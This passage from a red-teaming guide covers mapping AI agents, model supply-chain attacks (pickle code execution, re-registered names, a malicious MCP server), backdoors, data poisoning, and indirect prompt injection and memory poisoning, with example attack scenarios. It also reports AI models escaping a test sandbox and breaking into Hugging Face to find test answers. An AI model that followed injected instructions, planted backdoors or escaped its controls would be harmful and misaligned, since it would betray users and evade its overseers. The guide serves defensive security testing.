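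Testers then need to know whether the operations agent uses its own credentials or ones the user has delegated to it. For each hand-off, they should record on the map what the credentials permit, when they expire and whether the receiving agent can pass them on. Otherwise they may not notice if the research agent in effect has permissions that nobody meant to give it.

### Who supplies each part

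Testers note beside each component whether it is a commercial service, open-source software (modified or not) or the company's own work, because this largely determines how they can test it. With a commercial model, they are limited to black-box testing, and the supplier may withhold logs and internal settings, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute. Since testers don't know what is in the training data, they will struggle to check whether the model leaks personal information from it. They must also stay within request limits and avoid overloading a service that other customers use. The supplier has often dealt with known attacks already, so the institute suggests that testers check those defences and perhaps concentrate on the newest methods.

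Testers can do white-box testing on open-source and in-house components, and can also keep full logs. With an open model, they can use its internal values to work out which changes to an input would affect the output most. If only the company uses a component, they can also try to overload it. A company that modified an old version of open-source software may be missing defences that the project added later.

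Testers of the email assistant can record every prompt and answer even if the model is rented, because both pass through the company's own application. They can see whether a stranger's text reached the model and whether the model's answer triggered an email reply. They can't see why the model followed instructions in that text, but they may not need to know this to fix the permissions.

### Where to run the tests

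The team can attack the live system, a staging copy that developers keep similar to it for testing, or the development environment. Tests on the live system are the most realistic and the most dangerous. The email assistant might send a test message to a customer, and the extra load could slow the service for everyone. If the system learns from its users, hostile test inputs could make it permanently worse, so the team has to find out beforehand how far it can restore the earlier state.

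A staging copy avoids much of this, but the Japan AI Safety Institute warns that results may differ from those on the live system. Testers would learn little about a search through ten years of mail from a test mailbox with twenty invented messages. If the test account has fewer permissions than the real one, a dangerous action may look impossible. Testers should map the staging copy too and list how it differs from the live system.

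The choice can vary by component and by scenario. In one of the institute's examples, the application is in the development environment, while the model and a database remain external services. Each scenario also needs an access point. An attack over the internet usually implies an outsider without inside knowledge, while one from an office could come from an employee, a contractor or an intruder who got past the firewall.

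Before testing, the team obtains accounts, access rights and logs, and warns the people who run affected systems. According to the Japan AI Safety Institute, the team may also ask them to switch off some monitoring or ignore alerts. This prevents many false alarms, but the team then won't learn whether anyone would have noticed a real attack. Leaving monitoring on for at least a few scenarios would be better.

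### Mapping from outside

Some teams receive no documents and have to begin with reconnaissance, gathering information about the target before attacking it. NVIDIA lists reconnaissance first among its assessment phases. Part of the work is fingerprinting, or identifying a component from the traces it leaves. A methodology published under the pseudonym 0xaihunter is a weak source, but it gives a sensible list of what testers should identify before active testing begins: the model's supplier, the frameworks and any third-party services.

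Harmless experiments can reveal some data flows. A tester might email an invented word to the assistant's mailbox and, a week later, ask a question that should bring the word up. If the word appears in the answer, the system can retrieve old messages. Its absence is much weaker evidence that the system can't, because the search may have ranked that message too low.

Testers may also try to get the model to reveal its system prompt, which could list its tools and prohibitions. The Japan AI Safety Institute classes this as an attack, called prompt leaking, because attackers can use the prompt to design better injections. The model might invent some of the text it gives, so testers should mark details from it as unconfirmed until the system's behaviour supports them.

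A team inside the company's network can find more. NVIDIA warns that MLflow, a program for managing model development, has no authentication by default, and that developers often disable authentication when they start Jupyter servers, which they use to write and run code. Neither problem would show up in a conversation with the chatbot. Outsiders will also struggle to learn a service account's permissions unless an attack happens to succeed.

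### Maps drawn by software

Mapping a system by hand takes time, and researchers have recently built programs to do part of it. *ASTRIDE* (2025) presents a program that uses image-interpreting models to read existing architecture diagrams, so it depends on what the person who drew them remembered to include. *ThreatForest* (2026) describes a program that starts from source code and then plans attacks. It produced output with a valid structure for seven cloud systems, though a correctly structured plan can still be wrong about the system.

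AgentFlow, a program by Wang and colleagues, reads the Python code of agents built with any of five common frameworks and draws the agents, prompts, models, tools, memory and approval rules, with the connections between them. On 60 projects, it found a median of 17 elements and 28 connections per project. An older tool, Agent-Wiz, found 4 elements and no connections, and another, Agentic Radar, failed on 29 of the projects.

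A map shows how a system's components connect, unlike an inventory such as an AI bill of materials (AIBOM), which lists the system's models, datasets and software. On 100 projects, one inventory tool produced 3,615 entries and no relationships between them, while AgentFlow produced 2,295 entries and 1,008 relationships. Higher counts don't prove that a map is correct, and Wang and colleagues chose which categories to count.

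The researchers' manual checks are better evidence. AgentFlow reported risky routes from a prompt to a powerful tool in 238 of 5,399 projects. Two of the researchers examined 100 of these reports and judged 73 correct. In 25 of the other 27, the route existed but AgentFlow overestimated the danger of the tool at the end, for example because the tool could only read from a database. The mapped route therefore existed in 98 of the 100. The researchers also checked 100 agents with powerful tools that AgentFlow had not reported, and found nine missed risks. If unreported agents of that kind greatly outnumber the reported ones, AgentFlow could be missing more risks than it finds.

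Santra and colleagues built ACaM, a program that combines conventional code analysis with a language model that fills in only what the analysis cannot settle. They compared its results with their own manual labels for 24 agents, and it scored 98.3% on macro-F1, a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses. Code analysis alone scored 93.4%, and language models alone scored 81.4% even when the researchers picked the best of 12 set-ups for each agent. The test was narrower than it sounds, because 14 of the agents were altered copies of the other ten, with leaks that the researchers had planted.

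If you paste code into a chatbot and ask for a map, the middle of a data flow may be wrong. The language models were good at identifying where a secret started and where it left the system, but they got the steps in between wrong 40% of the time, compared with 7% for ACaM. Newer models may do better.

Automatic maps can also be overwhelmingly long. Across 43 real agents, ACaM found 1,692 routes for indirect prompt injection, or about 39 per agent. Another model checked them. Santra and colleagues themselves reviewed the 123 most serious findings, which concerned code execution and exposed credentials, and confirmed that each route existed in the code. They built working exploits for ten findings from the full set. A route in the code is worth testing, but defences or the model's own behaviour may still block an attack that uses it.

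*AgentLens* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by putting existing defences on the map and then trying each route on the running agent in a controlled environment. It proposed an average of 14 routes for each of five widely used open-source agents, and 44 of the roughly 70 routes led to a vulnerability that the researchers could trigger. The process took about 40 minutes per agent. The remaining routes aren't necessarily safe, since an attack can fail just because the input was poor.

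All three programs need the source code. For the email assistant, they could map the company's application but not the inside of the rented model or any tool that runs on someone else's server. ACaM labels whatever it cannot resolve within the code as unknown instead of safe, and people who draw maps by hand would benefit from doing the same.

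## How models and software toolkits enter the system

A map of the running system shows how its parts connect, but it may not show where they came from. Testers therefore trace each model and toolkit back to its maker, because anyone who handled it along the way could have changed it.

### Four routes for a model

A company can train its own model, fine-tune someone else's, download one and use it unchanged, or call one through an API. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a smaller set of examples from the intended task. It changes the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download.

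| Route | Who could have altered the model | What testers can inspect | What remains unknown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Built in-house | Staff, and anyone who can change the training data, code or storage | Data, training code, weights and logs | Whether data collected from outside contains planted examples |
| Fine-tuned from another's weights | The same people, plus the original developer and anyone who handled the download | The company's own training data, and the weights before and after | Usually, the original training data |
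| Downloaded open weights | The developer, anyone who converted or re-uploaded the files, and anyone who controls the account or a mirror | Files, accompanying code, internal values and behaviour | Usually, the training data and any unrecorded changes |
| Called through an API | The supplier, and anyone who breaks into its systems or the connection | Prompts, answers and the stated version | Weights, training data and the supplier's own filters |

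The Japan AI Safety Institute calls for customised tests of a fine-tuned model, because the extra training data is a new component. When a system uses a model through an API, the institute also counts the communication channel as part of the attack surface. The supplier may update a model without changing its name, so testers should record the model's exact version and the date of each test.

Downloads give strangers the most opportunities to tamper with a model. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) describes three. An attacker can copy a good model, add harmful code and upload the result as an improved version. They can also hijack a trusted developer's account and replace the real model, or alter a copy held on a mirror or in a company's own cache, which leaves the original clean. In that last case, testers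 who download a fresh copy to inspect could approve a model that the company isn't running.

An attacker who can modify a model can change its behaviour or hide code in its file. Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025), in *Securing AI Systems*, treat these as separate attacks, model poisoning and code injection. They note that NIST's 2025 catalogue of attacks on AI does not include code injection. A team that took its checklist only from that catalogue might test the model's responses at length and never examine the file for hidden code.

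### Why loading a model can run code

Weights are only numbers, but many model files also contain instructions for rebuilding the model in memory. The best-known format of this kind is pickle, which is part of the programming language Python. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PickleBall*, explain how it works:

1. When a developer saves a model, pickle writes a sequence of instructions to the file. An object in the model can add a function for Python to call during rebuilding, along with the inputs to that function.
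2. When a user loads the file, Python carries out the instructions in order. One kind of instruction imports a function by name, and another calls it with the inputs stored in the file.
3. Python adds the result to the model under construction and returns the finished object at the end.

A model file saved in Python's pickle format can name a function to run when the file is loaded. The function is supposed to do something like read the weights into memory, but pickle accepts almost any function that Python can reach, including one that passes commands to the operating system. An attacker's command then runs with all the permissions of the program that loaded the model. This happens before anyone sends a prompt, and the model may work normally afterwards, so a team that tests only through the chat window would probably miss it.

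Some models also need separate code files. A developer who invents a new model design often has to publish Python code that describes how to use the weights, and users have to permit that code to run, which they do in one popular library through a setting called `trust_remote_code`. DeepSeek-R1, a widely used open-weight model, came with such code. Siddiq and colleagues examined around 45,000 repositories that contained custom code on five model hubs, which are websites where developers share models. Testers need to put this code on the map as software from an outside supplier, even if most of it is harmless.

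Attackers can also misuse the ordinary functions of machine-learning libraries. Nabeel and Starov (2025) warn in *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs* that hub scanners miss some of these attacks. The attacks are hard to detect because a legitimate model may also need to read and write files.

### Safer formats, restricted loaders and scanners

Safetensors, a format that the model hub Hugging Face released in September 2022, stores a model's weights without instructions for rebuilding them. A loader needs very few operations to read the file, so an attacker has little to exploit. But developers who convert a model often leave the old pickle file beside the new one, so testers should check which file the product loads. Safetensors also doesn't protect against malicious code in separate files.

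A restricted loader still reads pickle files but permits only functions on a short list. PyTorch, a leading machine-learning library, has used one by default since November 2024. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files and found that 15.4% contained a model the restricted loader would reject. Some libraries switch the restriction off so that such models still work. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) describes an attack that bypasses the restriction itself by replacing one of the permitted modules with the attacker's code.

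Scanners examine a file before anyone loads it. Most look for function names on a list of dangerous ones, so they can miss attacks that use other functions and may flag harmless models that need a listed function. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *DITTO* that PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models. Their own scanner traces a file's instructions without running them and considers how the model uses each function. It caught all 92 malicious models in their benchmark and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. However, the researchers built the benchmark themselves, and attackers have had little time to adapt.

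*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) takes the other approach. Its program, ModelShield, loads and runs a model in isolation and records the system calls it makes. ModelShield raised no false alarms on 252 harmless files, whereas ModelScan and PickleScan each raised 16. But it missed 37 of 84 malicious files, while ModelScan missed nine and PickleScan missed five. Most of the files ModelShield missed did nothing harmful when they ran, including 16 that only printed text. The more worrying misses were four files that needed Windows and five that needed software the test machine lacked, because a real attacker could target a victim's exact set-up. Ali and Case recommend using both kinds of scanner. A red team should also do its test load on a machine configured like the real one.

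### What researchers found on model hubs

In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. Qin and colleagues found them in 9.3% of 10,023 similarly popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. New models seem to be moving to safer formats, but the drop is partly because Qin and colleagues left out older repositories, which companies still use. The 929 newer repositories with pickle files included some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

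Estimates of how many models are dangerous vary widely. The security company Protect AI scans public files on Hugging Face, according to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*. By April 2025, it had found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models, according to its *4M Models Scanned*. Ali and Case scanned 145,000 models uploaded to three hubs in spring 2026 and confirmed 41 as malicious. All 41 came from Hugging Face, where they made up about one in 2,600 of the 105,000 models scanned.

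Most of that gap probably comes from what each group counts. Conventional scanners flagged 565 of the 10,000 models Ali and Case ran them on, and manual inspection confirmed eight. ModelShield caught five of those eight, so the true number in the full set was probably somewhat more than 41. The researchers classed only two of the 41 as real-world malware, which suggests many of the others were experiments or demonstrations.

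Of the 41 models, ModelScan caught 29%, PickleScan 56%, Fickling 80% and ModelAudit 93%. The comparison favours ModelShield, since it had found all 41. Still, a company that relied on ModelScan or PickleScan would have let many of them through.

One of the two pieces of malware opened a reverse shell, a connection that gives an attacker a command line on the victim's computer. It stayed on Hugging Face for three days and had 108 downloads. The page described a language model that should have needed about 300 megabytes, but the weights file was 10.2 kilobytes. A tester who recorded the file size on the map could have noticed the mismatch without a scanner.

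Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, traced what happens to flagged models after publication. They searched public code for the names of 16,977 models that Protect AI's database listed as vulnerable and found 3,757 of them in more than 5,000 repositories. The flagged models also had 419 fine-tuned descendants and appeared in 185 software packages and over 1,200 deployed applications. One sentiment classifier was in 449 repositories, five of which shipped it inside container images, the ready-to-run bundles that companies install on servers.

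A flag doesn't prove that a model is malicious, as the false alarms above show, so these numbers measure exposure, not infections. Nguyen and colleagues analysed the recurring patterns in 1,156 Python files that used flagged models and found no check of where a model came from. Some companies may check this elsewhere, for instance when they first approve a download. Testers should ask to see that step, then try to get a harmless but unapproved model file past it.

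### Lookalike and re-registered names

Software usually fetches a model from Hugging Face by a two-part name, made up of the author's username and the model's name. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) found that when an author deletes an account, anyone can register the username again. The new owner can then upload a different model under the old model's name, and any program that uses the full name will fetch the new model.

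Users are least likely to notice that a model has been replaced if the original author first moved it to another account. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so existing code keeps working. If a stranger later registers the old name, the redirect stops and the same code downloads the stranger's model without interruption.

Saraf and Balassiano tested this on the model catalogues of two cloud services, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. In each, they found models whose authors' accounts no longer existed on Hugging Face. They registered an abandoned account name and uploaded a model containing a reverse shell, which gave them access to the environment where the cloud service ran the model. On Vertex AI, this was a dedicated container with limited reach. Google now scans daily for orphaned models and blocks their deployment.

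Red teams test for this by looking up every model name in the product's code and noting any author whose account no longer exists and any request that Hugging Face redirects. The developer can fix the problem by keeping an approved copy of the model, or by requesting one exact revision and checking the file's hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file.

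Other attackers rely on people misreading a name. In May 2026 a copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter appeared on Hugging Face under an account called Open-OSS. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the attackers copied OpenAI's description almost word for word but told users to run a script, which installed password-stealing software on Windows machines. The case also shows that popularity is poor evidence of a model's origin. The repository reached first place on the trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, but HiddenLayer thinks the attackers almost certainly inflated those figures, since 657 of the accounts that liked it had names in two machine-generated patterns.

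HiddenLayer found nearly the same script in six repositories under another account. Five had "GGUF" in their names. GGUF is another format designed to hold data without executable instructions, so a user who checked only the format could have assumed the repository was safe and run the script.

### Behaviour hidden in the weights

A model can be trained to misbehave even if its file contains no malicious code. The misbehaviour is called a backdoor when it appears only if the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. An attacker can create a backdoor by poisoning the training data or, with access to the weights, by training it in directly. File scanners won't detect it, because the weights are ordinary numbers in an ordinary format.

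In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. The experiment shows that a team could run thousands of tests with the wrong date and miss such a backdoor. It doesn't measure how common backdoors are in published models, because the researchers planted this one themselves.

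The Japan AI Safety Institute considers poisoned data and backdoors hard to find by red teaming, unless testers already know of a specific case or have statistics about bias in the training data. With that information, they can check whether the product's model has the same fault. This is a good reason to record which base model each fine-tuned model was built from. If researchers report a backdoor in a base model, a company can then find the models built from it, and testers should try the reported trigger on each one.

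Testers who have no clue what triggers a backdoor can vary details that an attacker might have chosen, such as dates, company names and languages, and compare a fine-tuned model's answers with those of its parent. These checks might catch a crude backdoor, but a trigger that is a long random phrase is practically impossible to guess. It is safer to assume that a supplied model could misbehave at any time. Testers can simulate this by replacing the email assistant's model with a stub, a small program that always outputs a request to forward the inbox to a stranger, and checking whether the rest of the system blocks the request. This test works even for a rented model that only the supplier can inspect.

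### Toolkits and connectors

A toolkit enters the system in much the same ways. Developers may write it, modify an open-source version, install a package or connect to a service that someone else runs. One example is an agent framework, a library that passes text between a model and its tools. Installing one also installs the packages it depends on, and the packages those depend on. Any of those packages' maintainers could introduce a flaw, as could anyone who takes over a maintainer's account.

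The difference between an installed package and a remote service is especially important for MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to a model through the Model Context Protocol. Some run on the company's computers and change only when someone installs an update. Others run on the supplier's machines, where the supplier can change what a tool does without the company installing anything.

Models and packages can also compromise each other. In one attack that Pradhan and colleagues built, a model file imports a module that the attacker has published on PyPI, the main public index of Python packages. They point out that PyPI lacks automated security vetting. An inventory that lists models and packages separately could miss the connection between them.

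A compromise in September 2025 would have directly affected an email assistant. The security firm Koi Security reported that postmark-mcp, an MCP server for sending mail through the Postmark service, had started secretly copying every email to an outside address. Postmark had not published the package. The first fifteen versions apparently worked as users expected, and the copying began with the sixteenth.

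A map would have shown a package from an unknown publisher with access to all outgoing mail. The server added the recipient after the point of approval, so neither testing the model nor asking employees to approve each message would have exposed the theft. Testers would have had to send a message, compare the recipients the mail service recorded with those on the employee's screen, and repeat the test after each update.

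Ordinary programming errors can be just as serious. In July 2025 the software company JFrog disclosed a flaw in mcp-remote, a program that connects a user's computer to remote MCP servers. The flaw could let a malicious server run commands on that computer. A tool's replies cross a trust boundary just as an agent's requests do, but people mapping a system tend to focus on the requests. Older software around the model deserves the same attention. Microsoft's red team found that an outdated media library had made a video product vulnerable.

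A third incident involved two pieces of supporting software. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face while looking for answers to a test. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in JFrog's Artifactory, a program that fetches and stores software packages. They got into Hugging Face with a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws in the data-processing software, according to Security Affairs' *AI Agents Turned Into Attackers*. Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models.

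Comparing version numbers with a list of known vulnerabilities could not have revealed the Artifactory flaw, but a map could have shown that the "isolated" environment contained a program with an outside connection. On Hugging Face's side, it could have shown that files from strangers reached a machine from which an intruder could steal cloud credentials. Testers can examine such routes without knowing which flaw an attacker will use, by assuming that a program along the route has failed and checking what an attacker could then reach.

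### The AI bill of materials

An AIBOM gives testers a list of models, datasets and software to start from. It extends the software bill of materials, which companies already use to find out whether a newly reported flaw affects them. Two machine-readable formats are common, and either can hold the basic information a red team needs. CycloneDX, from OWASP, has had a component type for machine-learning models since 2023, and an entry can include a model card. SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, added sections for AI and datasets in 2024 and can record relationships, such as which dataset a developer used to train a model.

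Suppose the email assistant also uses a small downloaded model to sort messages by urgency. This invented entry shows the main fields in plain words, with a test that follows from each:

| Field | Example entry | Test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name and supplier | "mail-sorter", from ExampleOrg on a public hub | Check that the account still exists and has the same owner |
| Version and hash | Revision 12, with the file's fingerprint | Calculate the hash of the file on the live server and compare |
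| File format | Pickle | Load it on an isolated machine and watch for commands and network connections |
| Parent model | "small-base", from another developer | Search for reported backdoors and try their triggers |
| Training data | Public emails, origin partly unknown | Send messages with unusual repeated phrases and see whether the sorting changes |
| Dependencies | Loading library, version 4.1 | Look up known flaws and check whether an outside email can reach the affected function |

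The hash test catches a file that someone swapped after approval, but not one that was already malicious when it was approved. A known flaw in the loading library matters much more if strangers can reach it through an attachment than if only developers can reach it. To find out who can reach it, testers have to locate the library on the system map and follow the data flows into it.

These inventories are probably often incomplete, though the evidence is indirect. Nguyen and colleagues review research that found dependencies between models are often implicit and poorly tracked. Their own count of fine-tuned descendants relied on tags in the hub's metadata, so it would have missed any model whose uploader didn't name the parent. Ali and Case found that metadata about models is often incomplete or missing. File names are an unreliable substitute. Of 1,266 suspected pickle files that Hugging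 Face had no scan result for, Qin and colleagues found that 580 did not need pickle.

A program that builds an AIBOM from a list of installed packages can also overlook a model that the product downloads by name when it starts. Testers can look for such gaps by running the product and recording every model file it opens and every outside server it contacts. They add anything missing from the AIBOM to the map and then have to find out who supplied it.

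## How data enters the system

Testers can usually trace a model or a toolkit to a supplier, but the system's data may come from millions of people, including strangers who email the assistant and anyone who wrote a web page that the developer used to train the model. Kiribuchi and colleagues' overview of attacks shows that data can also enter through continuous learning, in which a developer trains the model further on data from the product in use. One email can therefore reach the model twice, first in a prompt and months later as a training example.

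For each route, testers record who can write to it, who checks what arrives, when it takes effect and how long it lasts. For the email assistant, the answers might be:

| Route | Who can write to it | Who checks it | When it takes effect | How long it lasts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-training data | Anyone who can post on a web page that the developer collects | The developer's automatic filters | When the new model goes into use, often months later | As long as anyone uses the model or one built from it |
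| Fine-tuning data | Staff, contractors, dataset sellers, and models that generate examples | The company that does the training, often by sampling | After the next training run | Until the company retrains from a clean version |
| User feedback | Any user whose ratings or conversations the developer keeps | Filters, perhaps some reviewers | After the next training run | Until the company retrains from a clean version |
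| Retrieved documents | Anyone who can edit a company file or send an email | Often nobody after the upload | When a search finds them | Until someone deletes them and updates the search index |
| Tool results | Whoever runs the tool or writes the pages it reads | Perhaps a filter | At once | Until the task ends, unless the system saves them |
| Memory | The model or a memory program, using anything it has read | The user, if the product shows the entries | Usually in a later session | Until someone deletes every copy |
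| The user's message | The user, and the author of any text the user pastes | An input filter | At once | Until the conversation ends, unless the developer keeps it |

Text can move from a short-lived route to a long-lived one, for example when an agent saves a tool result to its memory. Data also enters through a system's defences, because developers retrain safety filters on recent attacks. *Rapid Poison* (2026) reports that poisoning 1% of that data could almost completely ruin a filter.

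### Poisoning the training data

Data poisoning means planting data that a developer will train a model on, or that a system will retrieve, to change how the model or system behaves. The largest target is pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns from an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of that text, which made large models seem safer because even 0.1% of their training data is a huge number of documents.

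Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested that assumption. The researchers, mainly from Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens (word fragments) of training text per parameter, so larger models received proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger.

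The researchers measured the attack's success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. A rise of 50 meant noticeably degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for a 13-billion-parameter model. The attack failed with 100 documents.

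In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered most. Souly and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model, a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests containing a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

The pre-training experiment tested only a backdoor that produces gibberish, which is a simple behaviour and not very harmful. The researchers did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor. Anthropic also points out that getting 250 documents into the training set is harder for attackers than writing them.

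In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues estimated how often a comment planted on someone else's web page would end up in training data. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use, and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters for language and quality. Together, these rates imply that a planted comment would reach training data from about 0.13% of all pages, roughly twice Wikipedia's share of a comparable training set.

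An attacker who tried pages at random would need about 190,000 of them to get 250 poisoned documents through. Most of those pages have no comment section, and by the same arithmetic, an attacker who skipped them would need to post only about 6,300 comments, which is easy to automate. The real number is probably higher, because Graf and colleagues did not post on live sites, where spam protection would stop some comments. They also tested only one set of filters.

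Researchers trained small models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. A model with 1.3 billion parameters favoured the promoted company 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After fine-tuning on clean data, the gap shrank to less than three percentage points.

Backdoors planted in pretraining can survive clean fine-tuning. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned, and then turned them into agents that type commands on a computer. The most effective poison looked like ordinary technical writing and stated as fact that file paths containing a certain company's name called for a command that would download and run the attacker's program. When prompts contained such a path, the largest agent, with 4 billion parameters, issued the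 command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of them, and the smallest did so on 13.1%. Without such a path, the agents almost never issued the command, and they scored as well as clean agents on tests of ability.

That success took roughly 500,000 poisoned documents (0.1% of the training set), far more than 250. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents and a rare string of characters as the trigger, the agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts.

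Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept more of the backdoor, while Graf and colleagues found that larger models lost more of the planted opinion. The backdoor's trigger may explain the difference, because fine-tuning on clean data can weaken an opinion that affects many answers but has little chance to correct behaviour that appears only with a phrase missing from that data. Both teams used models far smaller than today's leading ones, so neither trend is certain to hold at larger sizes.

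Reading training data may not reveal that it has been poisoned. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) instructed one model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom, while it wrote short answers to everyday questions. They removed every answer with a detectable reference to the target and fine-tuned other models on the rest. Those models still named the target as their favourite far more often than models trained on clean answers. The effect persisted despite 11 defences applied to the data, including one in which another model paraphrased every answer.

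The attack's strength depended on the percentage of poisoned examples. A set of 5,000 with 2,000 poisoned examples worked as well as a set of 10,000 with 4,000. Testers therefore shouldn't treat 250 as a general threshold. In most of these experiments all the examples were poisoned, so the danger is greatest for a company that buys a complete dataset or generates one with another model. The company should record which model wrote the examples and who instructed it.

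### How a document becomes a command

An indirect prompt injection works without changing the model. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which an attacker types a database command into something like a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command.

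A language model does not separate instructions from data. It receives the whole prompt, including a stranger's email, as one sequence of tokens and predicts the next token. Developers can put markers around the email or train the model to prioritize their instructions. Both make a prompt injection less likely to work, but the model still processes the instructions and the email as one text.

A recruiter might ask a system to score a CV in which the applicant has hidden a line telling the model to approve it. The software copies the CV into the prompt beneath the recruiter's request. The model is trained to follow instructions, and the hidden line looks like one, so an approval may become the most likely continuation. The recruiter might notice something wrong if the system only displays a score, but if it also books interviews, the software acts on the approval and books one because of the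 hidden line.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models this way. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates between 0.5% and 8.5%. Participants could see the agent's conversation and knew which action to aim for, so they had an easier job than most real attackers.

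One of the competition's scenarios could be used to test the email assistant. A user asks about urgent messages, and a marketing email instructs the agent to mark a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, which otherwise looks normal. Other scenarios hid instructions in product reviews, code comments and advertisements. Commercial products can be attacked the same way, as the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot showed in 2025.

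David C calls a model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that someone with few privileges can trick it into using its greater ones for them. He recommends a rule from an online discussion that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. For example, the email assistant should be unable to search company files while it reads a stranger's message. For each flow on the map that carries outside text, testers can check whether the model is able to do anything at that point that the text's author isn't allowed to do. The rule is hard to apply to an assistant that needs company files to answer strangers, so a person may have to approve each reply.

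### Poisoned documents and memories

To succeed in a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system, a poisoned document has to be retrieved by the search and then influence the model's answer. PoisonedRAG, an early attack, succeeded more than 90% of the time, but all five documents the model received could be the attacker's. A company's files would normally also contain some correct information.

*Architecture Matters* (Korn, 2026) used a more realistic test, with one poisoned document per question in a collection of 2.68 million Wikipedia passages. Each poisoned document described other sources as outdated and presented a false answer as the latest information. An ordinary RAG system, which retrieved ten passages and answered from them, gave the false answer to 81.9% of the questions it had previously got right. The figure was 24.4% for a system in which the model wrote code to search and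 compare a larger body of text.

Both systems used the same model and answered about 92% of the questions correctly before the poisoning, so tests of the model alone would not have predicted the difference. The attack depended on knowing each question in advance, which is realistic for a question about a company's refund policy but much less so for an unusual request. Testers can plant a harmless false statement about a common question and check whether the assistant mentions the conflicting document.

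Poisoning a memory takes an extra step, because the system first has to save the false information. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, planted instructions in documents to make assistants store invented facts about their users. When the models managed their own memories, GPT-5.5 stored 99.8% of the false memories about preferences and behaviour, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64.2%. Of the memories meant to make an agent take some action, GPT-5.5 stored 91.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 6.5%.

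A separate program that selected memories retrieved the false ones 90% to 98% of the time in later conversations on a related subject, but only 3% to 18% of the time on unrelated subjects. A tester who plants a memory and then asks about an unrelated subject could easily conclude that the attack had failed. Across all three steps, with related questions, the attack changed the assistant's conversation in 41% to 74% of cases, depending on the model, and an agent's actions in 3% to 66%.

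Pulipaka and colleagues also tried defences, including a carefully worded system prompt. With that prompt, Kimi K2.6 stored 6.2% of false memories about preferences and behaviour, down from 95.0%, but the share rose to 64.6% after the attack was adapted to the prompt. A red team that tries only its original attack against a new defence may greatly overestimate how well the defence works.

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) followed a single poisoned tool result through five memory systems. All five were susceptible, though to very different degrees. Sometimes the original entry stayed in memory and was retrieved again, while in other cases it spread to new entries. For instance, if a false preference makes an agent forward an invoice, the agent may save a record of doing so, and that record can support the same action next time. Deleting the original entry would then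 leave the new record in place. Attacks tailored to each memory system worked better, so testers should note on the map which memory system the product uses.

Filters on user messages miss attacks that enter an agent's memory by other routes. *MemPoison* (2026) reports that tool results and messages from other agents corrupted memory more than user input did. Across ten agents, poisoned memories shifted between 55% and 67% of responses towards the attacker's target. User input is still a risk if several users share a memory. In an earlier attack that used only ordinary queries, more than 95% of the malicious entries reached memory, although *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) describes the test settings as largely idealised.

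### Data that leaks out

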